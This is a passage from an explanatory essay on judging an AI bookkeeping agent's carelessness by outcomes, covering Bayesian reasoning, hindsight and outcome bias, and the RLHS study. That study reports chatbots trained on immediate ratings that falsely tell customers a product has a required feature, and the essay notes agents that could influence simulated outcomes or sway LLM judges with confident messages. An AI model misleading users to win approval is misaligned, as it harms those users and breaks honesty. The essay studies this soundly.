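For a series of jobs, it is easier to use odds, which here means the chance that the agent is careless divided by the chance that it is careful. The odds start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each failure multiplies them by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each success by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. After three failures in ten jobs, the odds are

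0.25 × 3³ × (0.7/0.9)⁷ ≈ 1.16,

which is a chance of 1.16/2.16, or about 54%.

| Failures in ten jobs | Chance that the agent is careless |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 4 | 82% |

After three failures in ten, the owner can be only slightly more than 50% sure that the agent is careless. Three failures is the average for a careless agent, and a careless agent is more likely to have that record than a careful one (about 27% versus 6%), but careful agents are four times as common.

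The calculation treats each job as a separate piece of evidence. If one faulty bank statement caused all three failures, they prove little more than a single failure would. The calculation also counts a job as a success if nothing has gone wrong so far, but some of those jobs may contain hidden faults.

She learns so little from a success because both kinds of agent usually succeed. She would learn more from a difficult job. If careful agents succeed at it half the time and careless ones only 10% of the time, one success lowers the chance that the agent is careless from 20% to about 5%.

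### When the result is fair evidence

Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, examined when people are justified in judging a decision by its outcome. Their earlier paper, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), laid some of the groundwork by distinguishing what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. Only the judge knows the outcome, so it can't have guided the decision, but it can still be a clue to what the decision-maker knew. If the owner doesn't know what the agent saw in the bank records, the fine makes it somewhat more likely that the agent saw signs of trouble and ignored them.

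Outcomes are most useful as evidence when the judge has little other information, especially when the decision-maker has a reason to hide what it knew. The judge can also learn from them about similar cases. Baron and Hershey compare this with drawing cards from a deck. Someone who doesn't know how many of the cards are red learns something from each draw, but someone who knows it is an ordinary deck and puts each card back does not.

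Suppose a customer's payment falls 12 dollars short and the agent attributes the difference to a bank charge. The log shows everything the agent knew at the time, including that three earlier payments from the same customer each lost 12 dollars to a bank charge. The agent's decision was reasonable, and it is no worse if the customer later turns out to have withheld the money over a complaint.

According to Lipshitz's *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995), Hershey and Baron criticised research on judgement by outcomes for failing to establish that such judgements are biased. Lipshitz replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. The plain form of this fallacy is "careless agents fail; this agent failed; so this agent is careless". He also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without deciding whether this is a bias.

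Judging by the invoice numbers, the dispute seems to be partly about how strong a conclusion to draw. If careless agents fail more often than careful ones, a failure should raise our estimate of the chance that the agent is careless. But it doesn't follow that the agent is probably careless, and with these numbers that conclusion is false.

### Which other evidence is worth using

The owner usually has more evidence than the result alone. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out which additional evidence is worth putting into a contract. In his model, the result depends on luck and on how hard the agent chooses to work, which the principal can't see. Paying the agent by result gives him a reason to work, but it also makes his pay depend partly on luck, which he dislikes. A fixed wage removes that risk along with his reason to work.

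Now suppose both of them can also see a signal, such as a log. Let x be the result, y the signal and a the agent's action, and let f(x, y; a) be the probability of seeing x and y together if the agent takes action a. The signal is useless if this probability splits into two parts:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a).

If the probability of the result and the signal, given the action, splits into one factor that depends only on the result and the signal and another that depends only on the result and the action, then anyone who already knows the result learns nothing more about the action from the signal. Holmstrom proved that whenever the probability doesn't split this way, a contract that uses the signal can make both sides better off, however noisy the signal is. The principal can give the agent the same incentive to work while making him bear less of the risk from luck.

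His example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The machine can fail in a part he maintains or in one he can't control. If both sides can tell which part failed, the best contract pays him more when it was one he couldn't control. Similarly, farm workers shouldn't be blamed for a crop that a natural disaster destroyed.

The same principle applies when the owner estimates the chance that an agent was careless. Suppose careful agents leave a complete log of comparisons on 95% of their jobs and careless ones on 40%, whether or not the job fails. Then 40 of the 140 failures above have an incomplete log, and 36 of those come from careless agents. An incomplete log therefore raises the chance of carelessness from 43% to 90%, while a complete one lowers it to 24%. A confident closing message would not change the chance if both kinds of agent wrote one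 equally often.

Holmstrom's result assumes that the signal costs nothing, and it doesn't give the size of the benefit, which can be negligible. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring when the agent doesn't mind risk, since he can bear the whole result himself, or when there is no uncertainty afterwards about how the action led to the result. Dye and Sridharan (2005), in *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, studied an agent who must both produce a project and announce honestly when it is ready. In that case, whether a signal belongs in the contract also depends on how severe the conflict between the two sides is.

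The owner could save money by reading the log only after a bad result. Holmstrom notes that collecting a signal this way is common in practice and that the signal remains informative. But careless agents succeed on 70% of their jobs, so she would never check most of their work. Reading some logs at random, which Holmstrom also mentions, would cover some of those jobs too.

People seem to stop looking for information too soon. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which evaluators could acquire signals about a candidate before judging him or her. They acquired 2.3 signals on average, and none in 25% of cases. In about half of all cases, one more signal would have been worth over 50 cents to someone who used Bayes' rule. Evaluators who had to take information did better.

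### Comparing agents who faced the same conditions

Other agents' results can also help in interpreting a failure. Suppose the bank's statements were faulty for a whole quarter, so that careful agents failed on 60% of jobs and careless ones on 70%. Of 1,000 jobs, 620 would fail, 140 of them handled by careless agents. One failure would then raise the chance that an agent was careless only from 20% to 23%.

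The owner may not know that the statements were faulty, but she can ask other companies that use the same bank. If six out of ten also received a fine, her agent's failure is weak evidence that it was careless. If none did, she can rule out much of the bad luck that would have affected all the companies. Holmstrom observes that companies similarly judge managers against what they could have achieved in the current economy.

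Even so, real contracts generally omit formal comparisons of this kind, according to *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014). To tell whether that is a mistake, researchers need to know how much the comparison is worth, which is hard to calculate in Holmstrom's general model. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* mentions studies that looked for informative signals missing from chief executives' contracts to test whether their pay is efficient.

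With AI agents, this comparison can hide the agent's own faults. If all ten companies use the same AI model, they may share a fault in the model as well as a faulty bank statement, and ten fines would look like bad luck even if the model caused them. The owner would learn more by comparing her agent with people or with agents built on other models, though models from different developers also tend to make some of the same mistakes.

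### What would have happened otherwise

Even proof that the agent skipped the invoice doesn't show that skipping it caused the fine. If the bank's statement was wrong as well, a careful comparison would have produced the same error. The owner can't see what would have happened if the agent had kept its promise.

In the earlier example, careless agents failed on 60 of their 200 jobs, but careful agents would have failed on about 20 of those jobs too. Care would have prevented about 40 of the 140 total failures, assuming that careful work never causes a failure. After one failure, there is a 43% chance that the agent is careless but only about a 29% chance that carelessness caused the failure. If she wants the agent to pay the 600 dollars, the relevant figure is 29%.

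Having the work repeated can help her judge whether keeping the promise would have changed the result. She still has a copy of the original books, so she can ask a bookkeeper she trusts to make the promised comparisons, using the same bank statements the agent had and without knowing which invoice led to the fine. If he arrives at the same wrong income, keeping the promise would probably not have helped. This method fails if she can get only the corrected statements. It also fails for work that can't be undone, such as surgery.

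An AI agent can easily repeat the job, but it may act differently each time, so she needs many runs. If the error still appears in 18 of 20 runs in which the log shows that the agent made every comparison, its omission in the original job probably made little difference. If the developer has replaced the model since then, the new runs show only how the new model behaves.

A company with many jobs can randomly assign about half of them to a supervisor who makes sure the agent keeps every promise. Chance then spreads difficult jobs across both groups, so a lasting difference in failure rates shows the effect of keeping the promises. If the true failure rates are 10% and 30%, the company needs about 60 jobs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The result is an average, so the owner can't use it to work out what caused her particular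 fine.

Without a re-run or a coin toss, she can look for similar jobs in which the agent kept its promise. But those jobs may differ from this one in ways she can't see. For example, the agent may skip comparisons mainly when the records are messy, and messy records can lead to fines even when the agent does the comparisons.

### How doctors judge surgeons

Sarsons (2017), in *Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market*, used similar cases to study how referring doctors respond when a surgeon's patient dies or unexpectedly survives. The referring doctor is a principal who can't watch the operation, and their later referrals show roughly what they think of the surgeon. The data came from US Medicare claims between 2008 and 2012.

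Sarsons counted a death within seven days of the procedure as a bad outcome. Good outcomes came from the riskiest 1% of combinations of patient and procedure, and were those in which the patient survived and didn't return to hospital within 30 days. Only 26% of these high-risk operations went that well, so a success was informative. She then paired male and female surgeons who had similar experience and numbers of past referrals and had performed the same or a very similar procedure on similar patients. This gave 7,757 pairs for deaths and 6,979 for unexpected survivals.

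| Change in referrals per quarter from the same doctor | Male surgeons | Female surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| After a death | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| After an unexpected survival | +0.60 | +0.35 |

Before a death, male and female surgeons each received about 0.65 referrals per quarter from the doctor, so the women lost about a third of theirs. The men also received fewer referrals than they otherwise would have, but a simple before-and-after comparison hides this because most of these doctors had only recently started working with the surgeon and their referrals were rising. When Sarsons compared the surgeons with similar ones of the same sex whose patients had lived, she found that a death reduced referrals by 0.22 per quarter for men and 0.6 for women.

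Some reaction to a patient's death is reasonable, because a surgeon who had one patient die was more likely to have another die. But deaths predicted future deaths no better for female surgeons than for male surgeons, so they don't justify the stronger reaction to women. After a death under a female surgeon, doctors also became about 53% less likely to start referring patients to other women in her specialty, while a death under a male surgeon had no such effect on other men.

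Sarsons could match surgeons only on the patient risks in the records, and men may have received patients who were sicker in ways the records don't show. She therefore calculated how much sicker those patients would have to be to explain the result. After a death, a man whose patient was in the lowest risk decile lost about as many referrals as a woman whose patient was in the seventh. The man's patient would need enough hidden risk to belong in the seventh decile too, which seems unlikely.

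Doctors reacted less to a patient's death when they had already sent the surgeon many patients who did well. This fits Bayes' rule, since one failure is weaker evidence against a surgeon with a long good record. A female surgeon needed about 22 successful procedures in the previous year on patients referred by a doctor before that doctor reacted to a death as they would with a male surgeon.

A single doctor may never see enough results to judge a surgeon well. McCarthy and Richards-Shubik (2026), in *Learning and the Efficiency of Expert Referrals*, studied 4.5 million joint replacements and found that doctors adjust their referrals to the outcomes of their own patients. They estimate that with full information, about a quarter of patients would go to a different specialist, and outcomes would improve by a small but meaningful amount. The owner sees even fewer results, so after the fine she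 should ask the agent's other clients how their tax returns turned out, including clients the agent didn't suggest.

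## How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

The 600-dollar fine is evidence about the agent, but it can also distort how the owner judges everything the agent did before it. Suppose the agent used the bank's free online statement, which occasionally omits a payment, instead of ordering a certified one for 50 dollars. Given what the agent knew, the free statement had a 6% chance of leading to a 600-dollar fine. The expected loss was 0.06 × 600 = 36 dollars, so saving the 50 dollars was reasonable, even though the fine then arrived.

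The owner can now misjudge the agent in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was once you know it happened. She may believe that anyone could have seen the statement was incomplete. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as worse because it turned out badly. If she has this bias, she accepts that the risk was only 6% but still thinks less of the agent for taking it.

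Both biases can also give an agent credit it doesn't deserve. Suppose instead that the statement had a page missing, the chance of a fine was 30%, and the agent didn't bother to order another statement. This was careless because the expected loss was 180 dollars, but there was no fine.

| | Reasonable decision, bad luck | Careless decision, good luck |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight bias | "Anyone could have seen that statement was incomplete" | "That statement was obviously good enough" |
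| Outcome bias | "The risk was small, but it was a bad decision" | "The risk was large, but it was a good decision" |

Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can change both the risk people think the agent took and their opinion of taking it, and that these two effects can add up. A note from before the filing that put the risk at 6% would correct the first mistake but not the second.

### How likely the outcome seems afterwards

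*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes the experiments that started research on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Each group got a different outcome, so three of the four received false information.

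| Outcome of the war | Average estimate by students who learned no outcome | Average estimate by students who learned that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

In all 24 comparisons like these that Fischhoff made, using four events, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had occurred. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. If the owner's odds shift by the same factor, a risk of 6% becomes about 11%. The expected loss then seems to have been 67 dollars, so the agent looks foolish for saving 50. Unlikely outcomes shifted the odds most, so the owner may misjudge the agent most after failures that were hardest to foresee.

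The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 if they believed the British had won, 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 if they had learned no outcome. Similarly, an owner who reads the log after a fine may focus on a routine notice that statements can be incomplete, although she would have skipped it before the fine.

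Fischhoff concedes that some of this increase could be proper learning from the outcome. He therefore gave another 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know it. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had learned no outcome. The guessers who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't. The owner faces much the same task when she asks what the agent could have foreseen, because the agent couldn't have known in advance what she learned from the fine.

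Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) found the bias among 890 people, with an effect size of d = 0.60. Here d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. But *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and an effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons combined. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists another failed replication from 2024. Both failed replications also looked at symptoms of depression, so they may come from related projects.

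The owner therefore can't correct her judgement by subtracting 11 points. The size of the effect seems to depend on the people and the task, and a reader with no stake in a war in Nepal may react differently from someone who has just paid a fine. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at the 1975 paper, reports that later studies also found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings.

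### How good the decision seems afterwards

Baron and Hershey tested whether a bad result lowers people's opinion of a decision even when they know exactly how risky it was. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, an operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

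Across seven such pairs of cases, decisions scored 0.70 points higher when they turned out well. Each student rated both versions of every case, and many said they had remembered and repeated their first answer, which probably made the difference smaller. The researchers also asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no but still showed the bias. Four believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successes higher.

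Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, a larger difference than in the original. They tested only one scenario, but the result doesn't depend on a small sample of students.

The larger study also complicates the original interpretation, because most participants thought it right to consider the outcome. For them, the ratings alone don't prove a mistake. Only 44 people said that the outcome should probably or definitely not count. They still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), so they didn't follow their own standard.

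Aiyer and colleagues note that neither study included a version of the case without a result. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference is blame for failure and how much is credit for success. Some of it is probably credit, since participants held the decision-maker more responsible for a success than for a failure (6.01 against 5.51 on a seven-point scale).

In another experiment, Baron and Hershey had people decide whether to delegate. They asked 111 students in a class on thinking and decision-making to imagine that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them 20 dollars and a black card nothing. Half the cards in the ordinary deck were red, and nobody knew the proportion in the "mystery" deck. In one version, the other student chose the mystery deck first and then the ordinary one, and either won both times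 or lost both times. Participants then stated how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to let that student make two more choices.

| Result of the first two choices | More willing to delegate than before | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wins | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Two losses | 3 | 12 | 14 |

The student who lost had made the better decisions. Drawing a red card from the mystery deck is evidence that it contains many red cards, so the winner should have stayed with it. If every proportion was equally likely at first, the chance of another red card had risen to about two in three, but the winner switched to a deck where it was one in two. The loser had drawn a black card and was right to switch. Participants still became more willing to delegate to the winner, who had reasoned less well, although the choices were hypothetical.

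### Professionals who judge other people's work

Experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which anaesthesia had harmed a patient. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers, who didn't know the study's purpose, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

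The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The difference was significant in 15 of the 21 cases.

Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* summarises a talk in which Cheney described a related study, where pairs of reviewers independently examined the same malpractice claims. Their agreement about the care was fair to good for permanent injuries but only slight for temporary ones. Some of the agreement on the serious cases may have arisen because both reviewers reacted to the injury. Similarly, two reviewers who know about the owner's fine could agree that the agent was careless without giving the owner two independent opinions.

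Two economics studies from 2019 found similar behaviour outside medicine. In an experiment by Brownback and Kuhn, principals who could see how much effort an agent had made still rewarded good luck and punished bad luck. Gauriot and Page compared footballers whose shots were almost identical and found that players got better ratings when the ball went in. Aiyer and colleagues also cite research on basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that it gave almost no information.

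### When the outcome adds no information

These people may have been sensible, since a bad result is some evidence of bad work when the judge can't see how the work was done. An anaesthetist whose patient suffers a permanent injury may have made a mistake that isn't in the file. Caplan and colleagues' reviewers saw only a written account of each case, so part of the 31-point drop could reflect a reasonable inference.

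To separate inference from bias, researchers have to show the judge everything the decision-maker knew. Suppose the owner can see from the log that the agent used a complete free statement, faced a 6% risk and saved 50 dollars. Careful and careless agents who make that choice are both fined 6% of the time. The fine therefore multiplies the odds that the agent is careless by 0.06/0.06 = 1, which leaves them unchanged, so it doesn't justify the owner thinking less of the agent.

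Baron and Hershey asked participants to rate decisions about simple gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. They told participants that a fair roulette wheel determined every result and that the decision-maker knew no more than they did. In one case, a man could take 200 dollars or an 80% chance of 300. When he chose the gamble, participants rated his decision at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the 200 dollars, they rated it at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. The result changed the ratings even though it couldn't have revealed any hidden skill or knowledge. Brownback and Kuhn's experiment also points to bias, since the principals could already see the agent's effort.

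Participants might have taken "evaluate the decision" to mean "evaluate how it turned out", since people often call a choice bad when they mean that it ended badly. That interpretation can't easily explain the card experiment, where participants said whether they would let the same person choose again. They may also have doubted that they knew everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey accept this possibility, but argue that judges who are told they have the same information, and disbelieve it without a good reason, are still making a mistake.

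The owner may still have good reason to make the agent compensate her for a reasonable decision that turned out badly, for example if the agent promised a correct total. Baron and Hershey add that punishing people more for worse consequences can be a sensible general rule, since it's usually hard to find out what they knew. But outcome bias mainly distorts a separate judgement, whether she should hire the agent again.

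### Writing the forecast down

Warning people about hindsight bias is the simplest remedy, but *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. Fischhoff's second experiment also found no clear benefit from asking students to ignore the outcome. Their judgements shifted slightly less, but the difference could be due to chance.

A written forecast is a better record of what the owner expected than her memory is. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked participants to estimate the probability of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the participants tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

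As a result, although many events they had originally considered very unlikely did happen, they remembered almost no such cases. People who relied on memory would have concluded that they were good at judging which events were unlikely and had no reason to change.

Before the agent starts, the owner could ask it to list the main risks, estimate each one and say what it plans to do about them. She should add her own estimates and keep a dated record. If the record includes "6% risk of a fine from an incomplete statement; certified copy not worth 50 dollars", she can't later claim that the danger was obvious. She also had the chance to say beforehand if she thought the agent should order the certified copy.

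An agent's 6% risk estimates can only be checked over many jobs. If it gives 100 separate jobs a 6% risk of going wrong and 20 of them do, it probably underestimates this kind of risk.

The Nixon study is good evidence that people need such a record, but it didn't test whether they judge others more fairly when they have one. A forecast also covers only the risks somebody thought of. If a fine comes for a reason the forecast left out, the owner may still feel that the forecast should have included it.

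### Hiding the outcome from the reviewer

A reviewer who doesn't know how a job turned out can't hold the result against the agent. The owner could give an outside bookkeeper the written terms, the original books and the log, but not the letter from the tax office, and ask whether the agent did what it promised. This should prevent hindsight bias and outcome bias.

Hiding the outcome from a reviewer works only if the reviewer can't guess it. A bookkeeper who receives a single old job for review will suspect that something went wrong. The owner should therefore mix that job with several that caused no trouble, and remove any later correspondence from the files.

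Hiding the outcome from a reviewer also removes useful evidence when the log is incomplete. To limit bias without losing that evidence, the reviewer can write down a verdict before learning of an outcome such as a fine, then explain any change. A corrected statement showing a payment the agent deleted would be a good reason to change the verdict, but a sense that the agent's work now looks careless would not.

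The argument for blind review is strong, but the direct evidence for it is weaker. Caplan and colleagues showed how much the severity of an injury can change a verdict, but all their reviewers knew that the patient had been harmed, so the study didn't test fully blind review. Testing it would be fairly easy with an AI reviewer. The owner could run the reviewer many times on the same log, mentioning the fine in half of the runs, and compare the verdicts.

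Often everyone involved already knows the result. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) advises its staff to consider what was known at the time of a decision before they comment on it. Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* recommends giving physician reviewers specific questions about the process of care. The owner might similarly ask "Did the agent compare invoice 412 with the statement it had?" rather than "Was the agent careful enough?" This advice is untested, but in a related 2016 study by Sezer and others, cited by Aiyer and colleagues, drawing attention to people's intentions before others judged their decisions reduced outcome bias.

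### Arguing for the result that didn't happen

Fischhoff suggests that people who know an outcome reason backwards from it to its causes. He compares this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could have got lost. The owner could try to counter this by writing down how the same work might have ended without a fine, for example if the bank had included the payment or the customer had mentioned it in time.

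In 1977, Slovic and Fischhoff had people read about the design of scientific experiments. Those who also saw the results found them less surprising than those who only imagined them. Asking participants to explain how an experiment could have produced the opposite result reduced this bias but didn't eliminate it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication of the basic effect by Chen and colleagues, with 608 participants and d = 0.40 for the bias itself, not for the reduction from explaining the opposite result.

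This exercise has better direct support than most of the alternatives, and it takes only a few minutes. It mainly targets hindsight bias, though, so the owner may convince herself that the fine was unlikely and still blame the agent for it. She could also apply the exercise to a success by asking how the careless agent with the missing page might have cost her 600 dollars.

### Reviewing successes too

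Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a decision that turned out well. An owner who investigates only failures misses most careless work and may also misread the failures.

Suppose a reviewer checks the logs of five jobs that led to fines and finds that the agent skipped a second comparison in four of them. The omission looks like the cause until she examines 20 jobs that caused no trouble and finds that the agent skipped the same comparison in 16. The rate is 80% in both groups, so these jobs give her no reason to think that the omission led to the fines, though it may still be a broken promise.

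The reason to review successes is this need for a comparison, not experimental evidence that reviewing them reduces bias. An owner who knows how each job ended may still judge the logs of successful jobs more kindly. She should pick the successful jobs at random and, where possible, have someone who doesn't yet know the outcomes review them together with the failures.

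## Judging AI assistance by ratings and by later results

The owner may judge her agent too harshly because she knows about the fine. People who rate AI assistants usually have the opposite problem, since they rate the conversation when it ends, before they know whether the help worked. Suppose she asks an assistant whether she can deduct the full cost of a new roof this year. It gives a clear, friendly yes, and she clicks thumbs-up. Her rating stays on record even if the tax office rejects the deduction ten months later.

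A user's rating can also affect the answers other people get. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects people's judgements of a model's answers and trains the model to give more of the kind they preferred. If they preferred answers that sounded good but turned out badly, the model learns to give answers like those.

### Rating after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, suggests using hindsight feedback, in which people rate the help after seeing what it led to. Because exposing people to real consequences for the sake of training would be costly and ethically doubtful, a language model simulates what happens next, and the rater sees the simulated result.

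Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture. He can't see the specifications of the three on offer, so he asks the shop's chatbot. None of them has 8K. If the chatbot tells him this, he buys nothing, which is worth 0 to him. If it claims that the cheapest one has 8K, he buys an unsuitable television, which is worth −1 to him. A suitable one at that price would be worth 1.

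Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways to value such a conversation:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as "this television has 8K", and U(s) is what the customer's decision is worth to him in that state. b(s) is the probability the customer assigns to s after the conversation, while P(s) is the probability from a separate model of the world. If the chatbot has made him 95% sure of its false claim, that claim has a foresight value of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. The honest answer has a foresight value of 0, so a chatbot trained on immediate ratings gets more reward for the false claim. If the world model has the right specifications, the false claim has a hindsight value of −1, and the honest answer gets more reward.

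This works only if P(s) doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. A developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the simulating model's input. The customer still acts on the false claim, so the claim still lowers the chatbot's reward, but it can't cause the model to simulate a better outcome.

### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated shop with ten kinds of product. Each conversation concerned three options with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see a table of the features, some of which were marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask. In one conversation, the customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K. The researchers' scoring rule gives these utilities if option B turns out not to have it:

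| Choice | Price | Resolution in the chatbot's table | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,860 | 8K | 1,438 ÷ 1,860 ≈ 0.77 |
| Option B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| Option C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |
| No purchase | | | 0 |

If the customer buys a suitable product, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price he paid. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that option B had 8K, and he bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended option C.

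A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback. As the customer, it talked to the chatbots of two shops, made its purchasing choices and picked the shop with the better service. In the hindsight version, before picking a shop, it was told whether its purchase met the requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training.

They then trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. After training on immediate ratings with PPO, a common method, Llama-2-7B got an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average utility was −0.71, worse than if customers had bought nothing. After training on hindsight feedback, the rating was only 0.41, but utility was 0.18. Satisfaction rose and utility fell throughout training on immediate ratings, whereas both rose with hindsight feedback. Simulations of restaurant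 recommendations and advice on online courses gave similar results.

Training in the shop also had a small effect on a separate set of tests for invented facts. Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

### What human customers thought

The researchers also had 200 people use the trained Llama-3-8B chatbots, half with each version. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

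| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received nearly the same first ratings, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more useful chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, a participant's first rating did not correlate significantly with the utility of the purchase.

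This is better evidence than the simulation because real people were misled and changed their minds. But they were shopping with imaginary money in a five-minute study that paid $1.10, and someone about to spend $1,010 of their own money might look up the specifications. Participants also could only choose which question to ask, because the researchers had saved the chatbots' replies beforehand.

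The training still relied on a simulated customer. Liang and colleagues tested whether it behaved like a person by having 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The simulated customer picked the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched those of the participants 95% of the time. Because the test had only ten scenarios, a simulated customer that disagreed with the majority in 26% of such scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of matching it in all ten.

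### Where simulated hindsight fails

The buyer of a television soon finds out whether it has 8K, but the owner of the invoices was not fined until five months after she filed her return. A simulation that ended on the filing date would have shown her a finished return and no problem.

Liang and colleagues calculate how much a simulation can miss by stopping early. Suppose it covers N steps, and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before. If the benefit in each step lies between r_min and r_max, the measured difference between two assistants can be wrong by at most

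γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) ÷ (1 − γ).

As N grows, this shrinks towards 0, but sometimes slowly. If steps are monthly, benefits are between 0 and 1, and each month counts 1% less than the previous one, the whole future is worth at most 100, and the error after a year of simulated hindsight can still be as large as 88. If each month counts only half as much as the previous one, the possible error after a year is less than 0.001. The formula gives the worst case, and most advice probably has much of its effect in the first year. But for a pension plan or the price paid for a plot of land, a year of hindsight may show very little.

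The simulation can also be wrong about the part it covers. Liang and colleagues argue that such errors matter less than they seem to, because the assistant can't influence them and so has no incentive to create them. When they replaced the large simulator with Llama-2-7B, the small model they were training, its utility after PPO training was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings.

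But an error the assistant can't influence can still teach it something false. If the simulator wrongly assumes that televisions with an unspecified resolution usually have 8K, the chatbot will learn to recommend those televisions. The shop is also easy to simulate, since most questions can be settled with a table of features. To simulate the invoice job, the model would need information about whether the bank had left out a payment. If a developer let it get that information from the agent's report, the agent could again influence the simulated outcome, much as confident closing messages influenced LLM judges.

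Liang and colleagues describe a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, and the table didn't specify the racks for option C. A chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only option A had adjustable racks. He bought it and got the racks he wanted, so the simulated outcome gave him no reason to complain, but he had paid $180 too much. He would have found out only if the simulation had also shown him the dishwashers he didn't buy.

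This fuller version, called oracle hindsight, also improved both ratings and utility, but real customers rarely get it. For example, an owner who pays $900 to have her old books rebuilt sees only the rebuilt books.

Raters who know the outcome may also blame the assistant for bad luck, which is outcome bias. The shopping task hardly tests this because a purchase there fails when the product lacks a feature. For the owner's tax return, the free bank statement carried a 6% risk of a $600 fine but was still a better choice than the certified one, which cost $50. Suppose raters approve of every job except those that lead to a fine. The free statement then gets 94% approval, and the certified one gets 100% if it always prevents the fine, so training on these ratings would push the agent towards the more expensive choice.

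Averaging over many jobs doesn't solve this, because the ratings don't reflect the size of the loss. If raters subtracted each job's costs in dollars, the free statement would average −36 and the certified one −50, and the agent would learn the right choice. A developer could also show raters 100 simulated outcomes of the same decision at once, six of which include a fine. *RLHS* doesn't test either remedy.

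### Real results can mislead too

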